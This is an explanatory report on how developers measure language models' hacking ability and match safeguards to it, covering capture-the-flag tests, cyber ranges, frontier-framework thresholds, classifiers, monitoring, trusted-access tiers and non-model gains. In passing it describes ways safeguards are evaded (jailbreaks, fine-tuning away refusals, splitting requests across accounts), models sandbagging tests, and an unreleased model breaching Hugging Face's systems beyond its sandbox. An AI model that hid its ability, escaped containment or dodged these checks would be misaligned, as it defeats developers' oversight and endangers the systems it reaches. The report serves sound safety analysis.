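# Cyber safeguards for language models whose offensive abilities change between updates

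## Fixed language models and how their hacking ability is measured

Large language models are programs that produce text, including code and commands, in response to what people type. The most capable of them can find weaknesses in other software and write programs that exploit them. This skill is useful to security engineers repairing systems as well as to intruders. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore measure a model's offensive capability, meaning its ability to help break into computer systems, before they release it. The result helps them decide which requests the model should refuse, who may use a less restricted version and how closely to monitor use. They normally rely on that result until they release the next version.

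This practice makes sense only if the model in use is the same one that was tested. For most language models today, at least the model itself is the same.

### Why a released model stays the same

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets these weights. In the longest stage, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. Later stages reward useful behaviour, such as writing code that passes a test.

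To answer a question, the computer turns the user's message into numbers, runs them through the weights and produces a reply piece by piece. Unlike training, this does not change the weights, so the millionth user gets the same ones as the first. A chatbot can appear to remember people because the surrounding software stores earlier messages or notes and feeds them in again as text. Developers may collect conversations and train a later model on them, but they do this separately from the model in use.

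A system built on fixed models can still include a part that keeps learning. The GPT-5 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, describes a router that picks which of several fixed models should answer a ChatGPT message and that keeps learning from users' behaviour. Continual learning, in which a model's own weights change during use, would be a much larger departure from fixed models.

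Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. They usually choose one, stop changing it and give it to testers before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), three outside organisations (Irregular, METR and Apollo Research) worked on the "locked checkpoint" of that model. After release, the weights stay in use until the developer replaces them in an update.

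A product name can cover more than one checkpoint, so anyone who relies on a test result needs to know which checkpoint was tested. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model from Anthropic. AISI then received a newer checkpoint under the same name. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint had scored higher.

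### Flaws, tools and effort

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is a method or program that makes use of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. A flaw remains dangerous after it is published because owners still have to install the repair. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in its assessment of the AI cyber threat to 2027 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days.

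By itself, a language model only produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that runs the commands it writes, returns the results, stores notes and lets it continue for many steps. This allows the model to act on knowledge it already has.

Inference compute is the computing used while a model answers or acts, rather than during training. Testers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It is like the time allowed in an exam. A smaller model can sometimes outperform a larger one by working longer. In its August 2025 tests, OpenAI found that the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini did better on simulated attacks than GPT-5-thinking, probably because the larger model tended to make shorter attempts.

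Elicitation is the effort to find out the most a model can do. Testers use careful prompts, better tools, larger budgets and sometimes fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. They also need a version of the model that does not refuse, because a refusal can be scored as a failure. In GPT-5's biology tests, for example, the outside evaluator SecureBio found that the standard model refused every prompt in its agent tasks, while a version without those refusals did substantially better overall than experienced humans. Because testers can always try something more, OpenAI describes its cyber results as likely lower bounds.

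### Capture-the-flag puzzles

A capture-the-flag puzzle, or CTF, hides a short secret text (the flag) in a small computer system with a deliberate weakness. Submitting the flag proves that the solver got in, so a program can mark the answer. OpenAI's CTF set for GPT-5 contained over 100 publicly available challenges. Some require the model to break into a web service, others to take a program apart and find its flaw, and others to defeat an encryption scheme. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, and challenges at the upper two levels require at least two chained exploitation steps.

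The model gets a Linux computer with common attack tools and a scaffold that lets it run commands. OpenAI gives it 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12, which measures whether at least one of twelve tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in twelve is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². A model that succeeds only one time in ten would then have a 72% chance of passing. A high pass@12 score therefore shows that a model can succeed when given repeated tries, but it is weak evidence that the model succeeds reliably.

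That measure is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Reliability matters more when repeated attempts would set off an alarm, so OpenAI also runs CVE-Bench, a public set of real vulnerabilities in web applications, and scores the model on a single try.

OpenAI acknowledges that CTFs test isolated skills along attack paths scripted in advance. They do not test whether a model can plan a campaign, deceive employees, disguise its activity or adapt when the other side reacts. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that task-only tests understate operational risk, but the failures it describes would, if anything, make such tests overstate a model's ability. Solutions to public challenges may also be in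 a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a group of simulated machines connected like the network of an office or a factory. The model has to move through this network in steps, each of which depends on the ones before. In OpenAI's "Online Retailer" scenario, it must trick a web shop's database into accepting commands, find login details for another machine, use them to move there, and collect data.

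Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved from public CTFs to its own ranges because the CTFs lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network from which the attacker must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the range has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and that models attempt it with budgets of up to 100 million tokens and a standard scaffold that includes the usual tools of professional security testing. Each milestone counts separately, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

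AISI has a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau, so a range score is incomplete without its token budget.

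According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model had finished the 32-step attack before Mythos Preview. In May 2026, AISI reported that the newer Mythos checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed the other range, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results are striking, but the networks had no defenders. AISI describes its ranges as small and undefended, and it gives the model network access from the start. OpenAI describes its own scenarios in much the same way, and adds that they contain fewer distractions than a network people have worked in for years, which makes the best path easier to find.

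Researchers have begun to measure how much the absence of defenders affects results. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) tested AI attackers on several existing ranges, first without defenders and then against AI defenders. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. The defenders were language models whose success depended heavily on their monitoring equipment, so the figures do not transfer directly to a company with a human security team. They do suggest that an undefended range can greatly overstate the danger to a monitored network. The American research organisation RAND calls for evaluations to include active defenders in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, and AISI is adding them.

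### Time horizons

Scores on puzzles and ranges depend on which tasks are in the set. A time horizon puts tasks on a common scale, the time a skilled human needs to complete them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses this measure for software work. Testers assign each task a human completion time, run the model on all the tasks and estimate how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of coding agents, points out that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. A model with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled human two hours.

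AISI applied the method to hacking and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes 2.5 million tokens per task and applies only to tasks similar to AISI's own, which are self-contained exercises that cover only some of what a real attack requires. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

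AISI's tasks are also too short to measure the strongest models' horizons. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them that reliably, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. Testers estimate a horizon from how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so they can't estimate one for a model that solves nearly everything. AISI keeps the token limit and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models, and accepts that this understates what they can do. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a complete offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months, so even a perfect record on 12-hour tasks leaves most of that range unmeasured.

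### One update, several readings

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) shows how quickly CTF scores can change. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming work, scored 76% in November. Other tests of the two models, all reported in the November system card, gave more mixed results.

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
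|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CTF score | 27% | 76% |
| OpenAI's cyber range, scenarios with results for both models | 0 of 4 passed | 4 of 4 passed |
| Irregular's hacking challenges | 29 of 41 solved | 26 of 41 solved |
| METR's 50% time horizon (software tasks) | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 42 min |

OpenAI attributes much of the gain to compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long attack fills that window with command output. With compaction, the model condenses its work so far and continues in a fresh window, using up to ten windows in OpenAI's tests. Irregular had the scaffold needed for compaction but little time to experiment with it, and judged the new model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. METR also had the scaffold and found no significant benefit over its usual one, though it used different tasks and its error margins were wide.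 The rise from 27% to 76% therefore reflects both the new weights and the conditions in which they were tested, and the published scores do not separate the two. OpenAI still placed the new model below its "High" capability threshold, the level at which stronger safeguards are required.

This large jump happened at an update. The two scores belong to different versions, and OpenAI tested the newer one as part of releasing it. The scores are not evidence that GPT-5 itself became better at hacking between August and November while people were using it.

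An increase in a model's hacking ability between updates would not automatically trigger a new test. The increase could come from somebody giving the same weights a better scaffold or a larger token budget, or from changes to the weights of a model that learns during use. The refusals, access rules and monitoring would still be designed for the ability that testers measured before release.

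## How safeguards are matched to a measured level of ability

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A company describes in advance which abilities would require them, tests each new model for those abilities, and adds the safeguards if the model has them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published thresholds for hacking, in documents that the industry calls frontier AI frameworks.

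### The thresholds companies use

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares these six companies' thresholds. All six belong to the forum, an industry body, so the report reflects the developers' own view of their rules.

A company could set its threshold by the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. It could also use the likelihood and size of the harm, which matter most but are very hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum treats capability as the practical compromise, and most of the companies use it.

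Two thresholds come up repeatedly. One is substantial help to non-experts, which increases the number of possible attackers by letting people with little security training carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is autonomy, the ability to carry out an entire attack without human guidance. An autonomous model can work continuously and against many targets at once, so more attacks become possible.

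Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a marker of danger, since even careful owners have no repair to install.

Apart from these common points, the wordings differ considerably. The table summarises them as they stood in February 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month.

| Company | Attacker's skill | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderate, such as undergraduate-level knowledge | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
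| Anthropic | Not specified | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Not specified | Any of three outcomes: an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, automated use of critical zero-days before defenders can repair them, or fraud that does widespread economic damage |
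| Microsoft ("High" level) | Low to medium | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Not specified | Removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking |

Whether a model needs safeguards can depend on these differences. Meta specifies outcomes, and testers can check one of them fairly directly by building a well-protected network and having the model attack it. Google DeepMind's threshold requires an estimate of expected harm, so two teams could agree on a model's test scores and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold. Several companies use words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what these mean.

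Most of the thresholds concern attackers with limited skill. The forum notes that companies generally set none for skilled, well-funded groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its "Critical" level includes helping an expert attacker with ample resources develop new ways into well-secured systems.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

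OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two ways in which a model could do this:

- It automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets".
- It automates both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

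- Equipped with tools but with no human intervention, it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

High therefore means many more attacks of kinds that already exist, while Critical means a kind of threat that has no precedent. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how wide the gap between them is. OpenAI built this model for security work and released it to approved users in August 2026. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and that the two could be chained together. They also found over 400 flaws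 in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges. OpenAI still rated the model High rather than Critical. Researchers were in charge of this work, and the definition of Critical requires the model to work without them.

A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the definition of High for hacking vague and pointed out that models might make human hackers far more effective before they automate anything. The objection is reasonable, since OpenAI's High level for biology explicitly covers help to novices and its High level for hacking does not. The hacking definition presents automation as an example of how a model might remove bottlenecks, so less automated help could also count, but someone at OpenAI has to decide whether it does.

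OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask outside experts for deeper study, and recommends a level of ability. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the full board can reverse. The rating is a judgement informed by scores, so a high score on one test does not settle it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, was rated below High with a CTF score of 76%.

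Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI has kept the same level names and has since rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical.

### What a rating triggers

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must protect a model rated High from theft and tampering, and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders. Before using the model widely inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model causing harm on its own initiative. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

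OpenAI can also act before a rating is final. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High.

The safeguards against misuse work at different points between a user's request and a successful attack.

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should decline, such as a request for ransomware, and then rewarding it for responding the way they want. Some also train models to give a limited answer when the answer could have both harmless and harmful uses. A model might explain how a type of attack works and how to prevent it, without supplying a working tool.

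Classifiers are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model produces. Developers can give a second language model written instructions to look for dangerous content, or they can train a classifier on labelled examples, which takes more work but requires less computation for each check. A third type, called a probe, uses the numbers inside the model while it is working on an answer to estimate whether it is about to produce something harmful. Probes are fast, but developers usually have to retrain them for each version of a model. An attacker can sometimes get past classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or spreading the parts over several accounts.

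Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. One question about a flaw might be routine, but hundreds of increasingly specific questions about exploiting it are more suspicious. Automated systems flag users who show such patterns, and human reviewers investigate. OpenAI judges monitoring by whether reviewers can stop someone before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, so speed matters as well as accuracy.

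Identity checks help a developer trace what users have done and decide whom to trust. They also make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fake credentials, change employers or misuse access they obtained legitimately.

**Protecting the weights** matters because the other safeguards mostly depend on the developer running the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without classifiers, monitoring or identity checks, and can train it to stop refusing. OpenAI's requirements for High models include strict limits on employee access, strong login checks, encryption, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and outside audits.

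Developers combine these measures so that one can catch what another misses. It is harder to establish how much protection they provide together. According to the same forum post, OpenAI's misuse safeguards were sensible, but it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

### The inability argument

For a model below a threshold, developers argue from inability that the model is acceptably safe because tests show it lacks the dangerous ability, even without safeguards. OpenAI relied on this argument for years, and wrote in its April 2025 framework that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

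*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) briefly sketches the argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the first full version for hacking. It is written as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

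The conclusion is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To reach it, a developer has to establish each of the following:

1. Every cyberattack is either conventional, using techniques that people already know, or novel.
2. The developer can deal with novel attacks after release. It watches for them, revises the safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly in an emergency.
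3. For conventional attacks, the developer has identified the risk models that matter. A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. The paper's main example is a technical non-expert, perhaps a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
4. The developer has tested at least the easiest of these attacks. If the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
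5. The test tasks are a good substitute for the real attack. The paper uses two sets of CTFs, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
6. The pass mark is in the right place. It should separate the non-expert from the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.
7. The test conditions cover the ways in which this attacker could use the model, such as chatting with it or building it into an agent.
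8. The model scored below the pass mark in those conditions.
9. The testers drew out as much of the model's ability as the attacker could. They put enough effort into prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and the model did not deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Only the eighth of these is a test score. Most of the others concern whether the developer has interpreted the score correctly, and the evidence for them is often weaker. To set the pass mark, for instance, testers need to know how well real non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks. Experiments can estimate this, but paid volunteers may not behave like criminals with a strong reason to succeed.

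Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no evidence that they have identified every relevant aspect of the test tasks, or that low effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test might miss an ability. They also list ways the argument could fail. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. People who discover a better scaffold may keep it secret. A government might fine-tune a model on a private collection of software flaws and get results that the testers could not. Novel attacks might cause harm before the developer can respond, and the developer would have strong financial reasons not to withdraw its product.

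Findings about the easiest attacks also may not carry over to all the others, since a model could be a poor guide for beginners and still save an expert weeks by automating one difficult task. The template measures whether a person moves up to a higher level of skill, so it would not count an attacker who stays at the same level but attacks ten times as often. Goemans and colleagues list larger and more frequent attacks among the questions for further research.

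Inability arguments remain important after a model reaches High. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model of summer 2026, High but below Critical. The claim that the model is below Critical is an inability argument. For the abilities the model does have, OpenAI needs what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, which holds that the model cannot cause the harm given the safeguards around it. The safety of such a model depends on both arguments, because safeguards chosen for a High model may be too weak if its ability has risen to Critical unnoticed.

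### Access tiers and refusals

Strong safeguards hinder defenders, who often need to ask the same questions as attackers. A company testing its own network may want a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the most capable models.

Some developers have responded with trusted-access programmes, which create access tiers. An access tier is a class of verified users who get a model with fewer refusals than the public does. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026:

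- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen requests about hacking. The model's own trained refusals stay in place. OpenAI recommends this tier for most defenders.
- **Daybreak Red** gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI made that model by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, both to refuse less and to perform better on certain hacking tasks.

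Individuals and organisations can apply to either tier. OpenAI checks who they are, monitors their use, restricts what they may use the models for and asks them for legal assurances. From September 2026, it also required individual users to log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

To show how the tiers differ, OpenAI measured how often each model responded to advanced requests, such as those to bypass a login or chain several exploits.

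| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference on the requests OpenAI chose, so nearly all the resistance to them came from the model's own training. Those requests were at the dangerous end of the range, where the model would refuse anyway, so the result doesn't mean the screening is useless. OpenAI found that the screening blocks some legitimate, less extreme work, which Daybreak Blue is meant to allow.

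The figures measure permission, or what a model will do for a particular user, rather than ability, or what it is capable of. One of the two models completed 95% of the advanced requests and the other 2%, but neither was ahead on all of OpenAI's ability tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding zero-days and judging their severity. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit-writing test with a limit of 300 turns, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

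OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished AISI's simulated 32-step corporate network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is one fewer than AISI found in May. A model can therefore be very good at hacking even if it declines almost every advanced request from the public.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain requests without removing the abilities it has learned. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers can undo this training by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, or get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how much a model's willingness to respond can change with further training, but the example is imperfect because the same training also taught it new skills. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model altogether are still largely experimental.

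OpenAI bases its ratings on versions of a model that rarely refuse, because an attacker who gets past the refusals can use whatever abilities they blocked, including any that the testers missed.

### Four assumptions

Thresholds, inability arguments and access tiers all depend on four assumptions:

1. The system tested is the system in use.
2. The test found nearly the most an attacker could get from it.
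3. That ceiling holds until the next test.
4. The barriers can withstand a model of that ability.

Matching safeguards to a measured level of ability assumes that the system tested is the system in use, where "system" means the weights together with the tools and software around them. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation shows how the two can differ. Customers can choose a fixed version of the model or a general name that points to whichever version OpenAI has made the default. Customers who use the general name could receive a different model after an update without changing anything themselves. OpenAI keeps control of the weights by not letting customers fine-tune the model, but it lets them connect the model to a command line, web search and other tools, so two customers with identical weights can have systems of very different ability.

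**The inability argument assumes that the test found nearly the most an attacker could get from the model.** The developer needs the best score an attacker could achieve to be below the threshold, but has observed only the testers' score. The amount by which the testers fell short of that best score must therefore be smaller than the margin between their score and the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 60% and the model scores 40%, the argument holds only if no attacker could add 20 points or more through better prompts, tools or training.

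Nobody can measure *a* directly, so when OpenAI rates a model, it tries to allow for the chance that its results are too low. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, which amount to a larger margin. With a larger margin, developers also restrict some harmless models, so they have a commercial reason to keep it small.

Even if testers find the true value of *a*, it can rise before the next test. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how better tools and more inference compute can make a system more capable than its base model. In older safety-critical industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service. Goemans and colleagues also call for revising theirs, but in response to the discovery of novel attacks and other changes in the threat. For improvements in elicitation,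 they suggest that testers follow public leaderboards and technical communities. This would catch a better scaffold if it were published, but could easily miss one that an attacker keeps private.

**The barriers can withstand a model of that ability.** The barriers include refusals, classifiers, account checks, security around the weights, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach while it runs. They have to hold against people who want to misuse the model, and against the model itself if it behaves badly.

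The Frontier Model Forum suggests that tests of safeguards may stay useful for longer than tests of ability, because they measure how robust the safeguards are rather than how capable the model is. That is plausible for a classifier that a human is trying to fool, although the forum adds that performance can decline as attackers learn. It is less convincing for a sandbox, which is itself software, because a model that gets better at finding software flaws also gets better at finding flaws in its sandbox. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

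In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environments. These attempts test the barriers against the models' abilities at the time, so they would need to be repeated if those abilities improved.

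## New abilities without new weights

A model's weights stay the same between updates, but people can still get better results from it. Sometimes the model could have carried out an attack all along, and testers missed this. Other times, somebody has since supplied something the attack needed, such as a better tool or secret information about the target. The safeguards end up too weak either way. Harder testing before release can catch the first kind of ability, but the developer would have to test again later to catch one that depends on something nobody has made yet.

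### Missed abilities and added abilities

One way to tell an ability the testers missed from one added later is to ask whether an attacker could have got the same result on the day of the test, with means that existed then. If so, the testers missed it; otherwise, somebody has added it since.

If testers stop a model after 10 million tokens and an attacker succeeds by letting it run to 50 million, the testers missed an existing ability, because the attacker could have bought those tokens on the day of the test. If the price of tokens then falls by nine-tenths, an attacker with little money can pay for a run that only a rich one could afford before. Only the poorer attacker has gained an ability, so whether the price drop counts as a change depends on which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

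It is harder to say whether a newly published scaffold reveals an ability that testers missed or adds a new one. The weights could always have produced the right commands with the right prompts, so in a sense the ability was there, but somebody had to design the scaffold first. If a competent tester would have tried the same design, it is fair to say that the testers missed the ability. If the design took months of original work, it makes more sense to say that the inventor added it, though there is no sharp line between the two cases.

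An agent can also store notes on its past attempts, such as which passwords failed and which server runs outdated software, and read them before it tries again. The weights and the scaffold's code stay the same, but the tenth attempt starts with information that did not exist when testers examined the model. Deleting the notes would remove the ability they added, but not an ability learned through changed weights. Testers can let a model keep notes during practice attacks, but they can't reproduce the notes it would take on a network they have never seen.

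An attack that uses a private collection of undisclosed flaws requires both skill and knowledge. Testers can use published flaws to measure a model's skill at turning a flaw into a working exploit, but the knowledge of the secret flaws comes from whoever owns the collection. If a government already had the collection on the day of the test, it could already have carried out the attack, but no outside tester could have discovered this, so even careful testing can miss an ability.

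### Inference, systems and asset gains

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how governance should deal with such improvements, calls them non-model gains, meaning improvements that do not come from pre-training or the standard training that follows it. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, and Goemans, the lead author, also led the 2024 safety case template. The paper divides the gains into three kinds.

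| Kind of gain | What changes around the model | What it costs an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computing for each task, through longer runs or more of them | A charge for every run |
| Systems gain | Tools, prompts, scaffolds, several agents working together | Skill and computing to build, almost nothing to copy |
| Asset gain | Restricted data, expertise or equipment | Out of reach for almost everyone who does not already have it |

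An inference gain comes from using more computing while the model works on a task. The model can reason for longer, it can try an exploit, read the error message and try something else, or several copies can work on the problem at once. Extra computing did little for earlier models, but it began to help more from late 2024, when developers started training models to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results.

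Using more compute can also make up for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so an attacker whose requests a closed model keeps refusing could switch to an open one and run it for longer, without the developer's classifiers or account checks.

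Systems gains come from what is built around the model, such as a scaffold in which one copy of the model searches for flaws, a second writes exploits and a third checks whether they work. Only a few products built on language models meaningfully extend what the models can do, but developers may not think of those designs before release. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, although it changes the weights.

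Asset gains require something that neither the developer nor the testers have, such as classified lists of software flaws, decryption keys or a government's own cyber range. Very few attackers hold such assets, but those who do are often among the most capable, and outsiders can hardly estimate how much the assets help. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. That finding concerns data in general, so it gives little idea of how much a classified list of flaws would add to an attack.

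All of this costs far less than training a model. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open-weight model on 23.8 trillion tokens, followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 advanced chips. If all the chips ran throughout, the last stage alone took about seven million chip-hours, which would cost $7 million at an illustrative price of one dollar per chip-hour. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that one 100-million-token attempt at an AISI cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same number of tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

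A scaffold can be expensive to develop, since its designer needs skill and has to pay for many trial runs. Once somebody publishes the design, others can use it for free. The weights of a closed model do not spread this way unless somebody steals them.

### What a test measures and what a safeguard needs

Let *C* be the chance that a system completes a particular attack. It depends on the weights *W*, the inference compute or budget *B*, the scaffold *S* and the assets *A*:

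*C* = *C*(*W*, *B*, *S*, *A*)

A test measures this at one point, *C*(*W*, *B*₀, *S*₀, *A*₀), using whatever budget, scaffold and assets the testers had. The safeguards have to withstand the highest value that an attacker can reach. For an attacker with resources *R* at date *t*, that is

*M*(*R*, *t*) = max *C*(*W*, *B*, *S*, *A*)

where the maximum covers every combination of budget, scaffold and assets that this attacker can obtain at that date. If the test took place at *t*₀ and today is *t*₁, then

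- the missed ability is *M*(*R*, *t*₀) − *C*(*W*, *B*₀, *S*₀, *A*₀)
- the added ability is *M*(*R*, *t*₁) − *M*(*R*, *t*₀).

The weights are the same in every term. *M* rises when tokens get cheaper, someone publishes a better scaffold, or an agent collects useful notes. For real targets, *M* can also fall because owners fix flaws and improve their defences.

Goemans and colleagues similarly suggest asking what an attacker with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, because they think the upper limit of a model's abilities is increasingly hard to find. They doubt that even this approach would let developers foresee everything.

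The gains also reinforce one another, which makes the maximum harder to find. Extra tokens help little once a model has filled its context window and lost track of its work. A scaffold that summarises the work can address that problem, but it helps little in a run that ends after a few minutes. Testers who try each improvement separately could therefore see almost no effect and miss the large effect of combining them.

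In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used scaffolds that condense a model's earlier work. The newer models made good use of limits 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, while the older ones gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

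As on AISI's ranges, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is between four and five doublings, so each would add a little over five points, and the next five points would require about 100 million tokens. Testers can therefore keep raising the score for a long time, but each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

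The larger budgets were still affordable. An attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100. These costs add up for testers, who have to cover many tasks, but not for an attacker who cares about a single target.

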